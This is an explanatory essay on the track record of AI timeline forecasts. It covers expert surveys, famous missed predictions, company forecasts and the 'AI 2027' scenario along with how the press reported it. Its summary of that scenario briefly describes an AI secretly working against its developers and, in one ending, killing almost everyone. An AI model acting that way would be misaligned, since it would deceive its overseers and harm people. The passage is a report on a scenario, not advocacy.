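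Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in AI succeeding, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to work there. But the staff also see more of what AI can do. Later dates aren't automatically more reliable. Todd's check of recent forecasts found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while experts and superforecasters had predicted slower progress than occurred.

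### When a share of votes became a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported the average answer for rapid progress as a "23% chance". The institute later had to correct this result, one of the panel's best known.

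A share of votes is different from a chance of winning. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with an election. If a forecaster predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be far above 55%.

One of the report's authors replied that the method uses the panel's later judgement to decide what happened. This works if the whole panel will agree. Someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will, should expect an average of 23% of the votes for it. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer. Even in the unanimous case, a person who reports the median instead of the mean would answer 0%.

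By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The physicist titotal, who criticised the AI 2027 model, had helped persuade the institute to make the change. Wladawsky-Berger's summary that month still gave the result as a "23% chance". The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids this confusion by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

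The post also objected that even the "slow" scenario required a lot of progress, which might have led people to expect more. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. The report's author answered that people who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panel members thought AI had already reached that level. Later progress in programming supports the author's side, since public models now have 50% time horizons well beyond eight hours on METR's tests. But the wording may have influenced people's answers in 2025, and the institute would have had to test a different wording to find out.

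### Percentages and odds

The same post describes a much larger effect in a 2023 survey. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times as high as the second.

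The institute added the lightning example and switched to odds at the same time, so the example may have lowered the answers as much as the switch did. The report's author considers this a special problem with measuring very small probabilities. That seems right, since people who think something is very unlikely may write "1%" or "5%" without meaning much by the number.

Other changes of wording make little difference. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers in four different ways about extinction or similarly bad outcomes from AI, and every median answer was 5% or 10%. In dated forecasts, small chances of very early arrival therefore deserve the most distrust, since people may give them mainly to avoid writing zero.

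### How much of the date is belief?

The 2023 survey and its predecessor allow a rough comparison between the effects of wording and real differences of opinion:

| Comparison | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|
| Every occupation instead of every task | 69 years |
| Giving a probability instead of a year (every task) | 17 years |
| 2022 survey instead of 2023 survey (every task) | 13 years |
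| First degree from elsewhere instead of Asia (every task) | 11 years |

Wording accounts for the two largest differences. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable", because people may not have a date in mind until someone asks for one.

The answers still reflect real beliefs. When people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance for tasks, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. They all saw the same question, so wording can't explain that range. Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation.

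The surveys are fairly good evidence that AI researchers expected human-level AI much sooner in 2023 than in 2022, and that they disagreed widely about when it would come. They are weak evidence for any particular year. Even if AI Impacts had asked only about tasks, it could have reported 2040 or 2057 instead of 2047, depending on the form of the question.

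## Have dated AI predictions come true?

Most famous AI predictions of the twentieth century named dates that were too early. Many forecasts that people checked in 2026 named dates that were too late, and AI reached the predicted level months or even decades sooner. A fair check has to start with the prediction's exact words, because people often quote predictions without their conditions.

### The famous misses

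Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He wrote this in 1960 and reprinted it in 1965, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI predictions. The online list *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* gives the later date. No machine came close to doing this by 1980 or 1985.

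In the same passage, Simon predicted which jobs people would keep. He expected machines to take the tasks where their advantage was greatest, leaving people with work in rough and changeable surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face customer service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. The context shows that Simon wasn't predicting the end of human work, but he clearly claimed that machines would be able to do "any work", and that claim was wrong.

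The mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges, and they failed too. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. The two milestones aren't quite the same, but the latest year he allowed for had moved from 1989 to 2004.

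The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky may never have made a notorious prediction attributed to him. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found many other errors in the article, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

AI researchers as a group were less optimistic than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. The first two groups turned out to be wrong, but the third and largest has not.

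### Radiologists and robotaxis

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the current AI boom, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he then added, "It might be 10 years".

Two later accounts omit or change that addition. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, mentions only the five years in *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, changes "might be 10" to "10 at most".

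Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the ten years since Hinton's prediction, the number of radiologists working in the United States grew by about 10%, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but not whether AI reads scans as well as he predicted.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes between what AI could learn to do, on which Hinton was an expert, and whether hospitals would still need radiologists. That also depended on insurers, regulators and the rest of a radiologist's job, since diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. The US public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, so a hospital with an AI that read scans better than any doctor could still have to hire radiologists.

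The prediction about scans was too early as well. In 2025 most AI models for radiology detected a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them for a day's work. That May, Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie, he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Elon Musk has given dates for self-driving Teslas since at least 2013. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In April 2019 he said he was very confident that Tesla would have autonomous robotaxis in 2020 where regulators allowed them, and he predicted a fleet of more than a million.

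Tesla started a limited robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, about four and a half years after the end of 2020. By October 2026 its robotaxis had driven 3.3 million miles without supervision, or about three miles per car for a fleet of a million. Drivers who buy Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" still have to watch the road. Musk was therefore about five years early on robotaxis in a few cities. His dates for complete autonomy were off by more, and the gap is still growing.

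### Is AI always twenty years away?

A few famous examples can't show how often predictions fail, so researchers have tried to collect predictions more widely. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 indicated when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

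The predictions often differed by 50 years or more. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, more than any other range. This fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A cynical explanation might be that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough off that the researcher will have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

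Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Their best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, resulted from a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. As a result, some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, counted as both experts and non-experts.

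Armstrong then counted the predictions again, using four groups into which Grace's project, AI Impacts, had sorted the predictors. The table combines the new counts with median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* for predictions made since 2000.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date (since 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
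| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

People who worked on AI expected it decades sooner than outsiders did. As with the early dates from Anthropic's staff, the difference could come from better information or from optimists choosing the field.

Sotala (2016), in a blog post, accepted the correction but stood by the paper's conclusion that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive, because they still disagreed widely and many past predictions had failed. Psychologists had also found that people become good at predicting if they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait a lifetime to find out.

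These are good reasons to distrust any one expert's date, but weaker reasons to ignore experts altogether. AI Impacts points out in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that if ten people name ten different decades, at least nine are wrong, but the middle of their answers could still be close. AI Impacts also finds only weak evidence that people habitually predict AI will arrive in about 20 years, and little evidence that this habit is a bias.

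Twenty years may have been a good guess for some of these people. Anyone who said in 2012 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for between 2028 and 2037, which is still in the future and no longer sounds far-fetched.

### Why early mistakes come to light first

Until a milestone arrives, only predictions that set too early a date can be proved wrong. Someone who said in 1960 that machines would match people by 1980 was proved wrong in 1980, but someone who said it would happen in 2200 could be proved wrong before then only if it happened sooner.

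Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failed predictions, all of which had to be too early because human-level AI didn't exist in 2012. They thought it was a bad sign that the failed predictions had put AI about as many years away as the rest had. But a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had already passed, so the failed ones were bound to have put AI only a fairly short time away.

Predictions with vague dates, or none, are hard to prove wrong. In the 1970s the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that future breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". In a 1961 discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

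Cautious people also leave fewer predictions behind. Muehlhauser suspects that early researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it than Simon and Minsky did. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was an exception. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". His forecast was good, but it gave no date and doesn't make an interesting story.

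*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* includes only predictions that turned out to be too optimistic. It can show that such mistakes happen, but not how often, just as a list of plane crashes can't show the risk of flying.

Even a serious collection of predictions depends on where its compilers looked. Muehlhauser checked 65 predictions from the AI Impacts version of the database and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

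AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* reports that people who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give earlier dates than people in surveys. The project's rough guess is that this tendency makes the median date less than ten years too early, and that relying on groups who are already optimistic makes it about twenty years too early.

One way to check is to take every forecast from a past exercise and count how many came true. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried this in 2019 for forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but learned little. Many forecasts were too imprecise to judge, and it was sometimes hard to find out what had happened even for the precise ones. Forecasters had rarely given probabilities. There was also usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, such as assuming that the current trend would continue, so a high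 hit rate might only have meant that the questions were easy. Any single hit rate for technology forecasts as a whole is suspect for the same reasons.

Surveys avoid part of the problem, because the people running them choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened and judged them "just right" overall.

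That verdict didn't hold for long, as progress in language models surprised most AI researchers and superforecasters in 2022 and 2023. A separate Open Philanthropy analysis in 2023 covered a forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus. The forecasters in the tournament had underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

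### Forecasts that were too late

By 2026 AI had already reached many of the levels that forecasters had predicted for later years, so those forecasts could be scored. In Todd's check of 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were the exception. They were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

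Todd had made forecasts of his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The table gives some of his and some by others. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
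| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on METR's tasks | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

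Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. The results fell within his stated ranges for three of his five formal forecasts, and he underestimated progress in the other two. The only forecast that may turn out too optimistic is his median of $225 billion for revenue at the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster trend continued.

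He had also misjudged how test scores rise. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects another two points every year will predict 10% three years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%. (Doubling has to stop before 100%, so the second method also fails in the end.)

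The misses in the table probably share one cause, since faster progress than expected would raise all five figures at once.

The forecasters were too cautious about some things, but most of them, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Hinton had not been cautious enough when he inferred what would happen to a profession from what he expected AI to be able to do.

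### Mathematics, 28 years early

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median date. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems.

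The error is hard to attribute to luck, although a researcher whose median was 2054 could still have seen, say, a 5% chance of success by the end of 2026. AI solved a second prize problem two months after the first, and Todd writes that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Someone who had said 50% would deserve about seven times as much credit for this result. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

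Todd, like many people for years, had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which takes lots of work and money, from "insight", which takes an unexpected idea. They argued that people can predict grind fairly well but not insight. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and took its age as a hint that nobody was about to solve it.

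They were right that the date was hard to predict, and they recommended very wide margins of error for such problems. The range of possible dates for an unpredictable breakthrough has to include the near future as well as the distant future, but people often take "unpredictable" to mean "a long way off".

### Predicting one year ahead

Forecasters who expected rapid progress predicted AI's test results much more accurately. The research group Epoch AI, with two other organisations, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

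| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
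| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath result is impressive. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24% before the survey closed. Todd joined the panel months later, in August 2025, and predicted only 32% for a date a year further off.

The forecasters made their worst error on a test with Cybench, which measures hacking ability. Some thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because they would attract unwelcome attention. So the forecasters may have misjudged the companies' behaviour as well as AI's abilities.

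The survey's respondents also greatly underestimated revenue. Many expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Correcting that figure still leaves most of the error, since even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised the level in all three. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated the weapons risk, but the evidence is weak. If the three increases were independent, the forecasts would imply a 12% chance of all of them happening. Better AI raises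 several risks together, so the true chance was probably higher.

Accurate predictions about 2025 don't confirm the same forecasters' dates for human-level AI. Epoch AI compared those who expected it by 2030 with those who expected it later, and the two groups were about equally accurate about 2025. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much AI has to improve after that, which can put their dates decades apart.

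### Dates from AI companies

When the head of an AI company names a date, it may be a forecast, a goal or an advertisement to investors, job applicants and governments, and it is often all three. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AI companies keep attracting money by making enormous promises about a future so vague that nobody can check them. That is a fair criticism of promises without dates, but critics can check a prediction if the company names a near date and says what will happen.

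In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest. He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" by about March 2026, but he didn't say whose code either prediction covered.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, judged that the 90% prediction had not come true, although AI was probably already writing more than half of the code Anthropic's staff added to its products and systems. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

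If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, what he predicted would happen within six months happened within 18, which just fits Todd's finding. If he meant all the code in the world, Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether he was right, because few companies are likely to use AI as heavily as one that makes it.

Even on the generous reading, the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how useful that code was. In autumn 2025, when Claude was already writing much of Anthropic's code, staff estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. When AI writes 90% of the lines, programmers may still have to do the slow work of deciding what to build and checking that it runs.

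Anthropic has also predicted something close to AGI. In recommendations to the US government in March 2025, it said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official predicted date.

Redwood Research made this prediction checkable by defining "powerful AI" as AI that can do practically all of the work in AI research, in scientific research that people can do remotely, and in most office jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction fails if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood Research put the chance of it coming true at about 6%.

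Anthropic never gave a probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but at other times Amodei and the company used weaker words such as "could". Redwood Research assumed about 50%, so a failed prediction wouldn't prove much on its own.

The deadline is still seven months away, but Redwood Research worked out that if Anthropic was right, AI should already have been usually succeeding by September 2026 at engineering tasks that take people in the company many months. METR's longest time horizon for public models in November was 27 hours. Redwood Research suggests halving METR's figures to allow for the difficulty of a company's own tasks, which gives about 14 hours. Anthropic may have stronger unreleased models, but the gap between 14 hours and many months is very large.

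Sceptics also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours. AI reached the 80% figure in April, and its 50% horizon of 27 hours is well above the forecast, although METR measured it on newer tasks. Redwood Research may still be right that Anthropic's date is too early.

A judge sympathetic to Anthropic could cite Amodei's description of powerful AI in an earlier essay. His examples of what it could do included proving unsolved mathematical theorems, which AI has done, and writing extremely good novels, which is much harder to assess. Checking the examples one by one gives a more favourable verdict than asking whether AI can do nearly all remote office work.

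OpenAI's goal was to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded. A company can improve its chances of meeting its own goal by spending money and computing power on it, which a forecaster on a panel can't do. It can also decide what counts as meeting the goal. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. Research managers might disagree about whether that is good enough for an intern.

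## What did the year in "AI 2027" mean, and how was it read?

AI 2027 is named after the year its authors thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their median estimates were later, 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland, so neither thought AGI would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction anyway. When the authors published new dates the following winter, several newspapers reported a bigger change of mind than had taken place.

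Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario "AI 2027" on 3 April 2025, after about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", but that the story showed only one of many possible futures.

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are clumsy and unreliable. By early 2027 they can do nearly all the company's programming, and China steals the leading model. AI then speeds up AI research so much that by December 2027 it far surpasses the best people at every mental task. Along the way, staff find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other they slow down a little, switch to a safer design and are lucky to get an AI that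 shares their goals.

### Why the authors kept 2027

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander said they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland also said that moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

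Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean there was about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. That is a serious probability for something so dangerous, but the title "AI 2027" alone suggests a much higher one.

The authors' medians were later than their modal year partly because many different things could cause a delay. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the example of a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None of them is likely enough to belong in a story made up of the most likely events. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

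1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.66

or 66%. A story without any of them is therefore faster than the authors really expected.

Lifland described a similar problem with writing a scenario month by month. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen. But it has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. He thought the team should perhaps have included more surprises, although critics would then have called each one far-fetched.

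### How they chose the title

The authors later explained in an online discussion that they had held an internal survey to choose the name. One of them had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. In hindsight, this author thought only the third would have been better than "AI 2027", and that option also came with a web address that included the year.

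Kokotajlo liked the title "What 2027 Looks Like" because his 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", had held up well. Before the survey, his colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". Another participant in the discussion defended the final choice, arguing that the alternatives would have drawn less attention.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the attention wasn't worth the damage to the team's credibility. He accused them of sacrificing "credibility come 2027" and "pretending to be a prophet" for short-term gains. He hadn't told them this before the launch because he didn't expect them to listen. One author replied that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake.

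Others defended the title. One argued that if AI had become extraordinary by the end of 2027, nobody would object to the title, and that if it hadn't, "AI 2029" wouldn't have been a better one. Another thought that people who expect AGI so soon should say so loudly, so others can take the danger seriously and they can acknowledge the mistake if they are wrong.

Both replies have some merit, but neither addresses the difference between the title and what the authors believed. People who expect AGI in 2027 should say so, but these authors thought it would probably come later. They also lost credibility before the end of 2027, since newspapers were writing about their "delayed" prediction by January 2026.

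### A large audience

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. Lifland told AXRP that the response was around his 90th percentile, meaning he had expected only about a 10% chance of at least that much attention.

These figures don't measure how much the year contributed to the scenario's success. Alexander already had a large following, and Lifland thought Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a great deal. Kokotajlo had a good record and had left OpenAI in a dispute that made the news. The story also ends with the death of almost everyone, which would attract attention under any title. To isolate the year's effect, someone would have had to publish the same scenario with and without the year in its title and compare the responses.

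Lifland thought the name "AI 2027" had led many people to focus on when AGI would arrive, more than the team had expected. He was glad that many now realised it could come soon, but some fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast. He had also hoped that more people would write their own scenarios, and was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. This is one author's impression, but he had little reason to exaggerate a drawback of his own title.

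"AI 2027" also invited sceptics to bet against its forecasts. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI wouldn't reach its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Those odds suited Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2028, better than Lifland, who put the superhuman coder at 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues soon worried that most bets people offered depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and asked for bets on other parts of the story.

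### "Delayed"

By November 2025, Kokotajlo was saying that AGI would come "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. On 22 November the authors added a note to the scenario's opening page, saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely, and that their median estimates had been "somewhat longer".

The note didn't prevent what happened next. After the group published its new forecasting model at the end of December, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the business magazine Inc. reported that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. AI Futures Project responded in January with a list of errors:

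| Error | Where the group found it |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident about 2027 | Guardian, Inc., Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal year with the new model's date, calculated from median inputs | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median | Washington Post |
| Treating a forecast based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

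Kokotajlo did move his median for AGI back, from 2028 to December 2030. That is a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Counting from the modal year of 2027 gives three and a half years. Confusing him with Lifland made the error larger, because Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035, four years after Kokotajlo's.

Inc.'s headline also changed the event predicted for 2027 from the arrival of AGI to human extinction. In the "AI 2027" ending where AI kills almost everyone, it does so in 2030, and the authors considered extinction uncertain even if AI took over.

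The group accepted some of the blame. It hadn't reported its old medians or its new modal year prominently, so a journalist who wanted to compare the same statistic in both forecasts would have had to search for it. Its website had also shown Lifland's inputs by default, with a label explaining this. The group switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs after the articles came out.

Readers who know the subject well have made mistakes too. In another online discussion, someone wrote that the authors had always described the scenario as faster than their modal year, and one of the authors corrected this to their *median* year. In China, several writers gave the scenario's length as 76 pages, though it has 71, which suggests that they were copying from one another.

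### The dates over time

The shift to later dates in 2025 was small compared with earlier changes. The table shows Kokotajlo's medians for different milestones. An Automated Coder could do all of an AI company's programming, and a superhuman AI researcher could replace all of its human researchers. The group uses "AGI" to mean "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every mental task.

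| When he gave the date | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | About 2070 (Lifland's guess) |
| Early 2020 | AGI | About 2050 (a guess) |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 |
| November 2023 | AI that can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
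| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AGI | Mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

The first two dates are the least reliable, because Lifland worked them out from Kokotajlo's estimates of a 30% and then a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040. A rise of ten percentage points therefore moved the date by 20 years.

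The milestone being forecast also changes several times. In January 2026, Kokotajlo forecast AGI for December 2030, and in August he forecast the Automated Coder for November 2027. He moved his forecast for the Automated Coder about two years earlier, not the three years that comparing those dates would suggest.

In August the group also began basing all its forecasts on the assumption that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues explained that they had never been clear about whether they were allowing for governments or companies slowing AI down. Their published notes implied that they were, but some of them had assumed no such slowdown. The change may account for some of the difference between older and newer dates.

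Since November 2020, all of Kokotajlo's medians for AGI and similar milestones have fallen between 2027 and the end of 2030. He has moved them both earlier and later within that range, usually in response to evidence. He chose a later date in February 2025 after Lifland and a colleague argued that good test scores would take longer to turn into useful work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their AGI medians forward by about a year and a half because AI agents had improved at programming faster than they expected.

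Lifland's median moved further, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025 and back to 2035 by the end of that year. By his own account, he found in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests, and he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Their arguments may have been good, but a forecast that moves for this reason adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

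### How accurate was the story?

The scenario contains enough figures to check as time passes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with events. They calculated how fast each measure was moving relative to the scenario and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when "AI 2027" came out, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

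"AI 2027" had AI scoring 85% on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best real score was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' old model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken curve they had first put on their website.

The overall figure also depends on how the authors combined the results. Averaging across categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. A simple average of the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this second method was worse.

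In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 49 months (32 ÷ 0.65) and arrive around May 2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo used their forecasting model to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff numbers, they got a date about a year later, in mid-2030.

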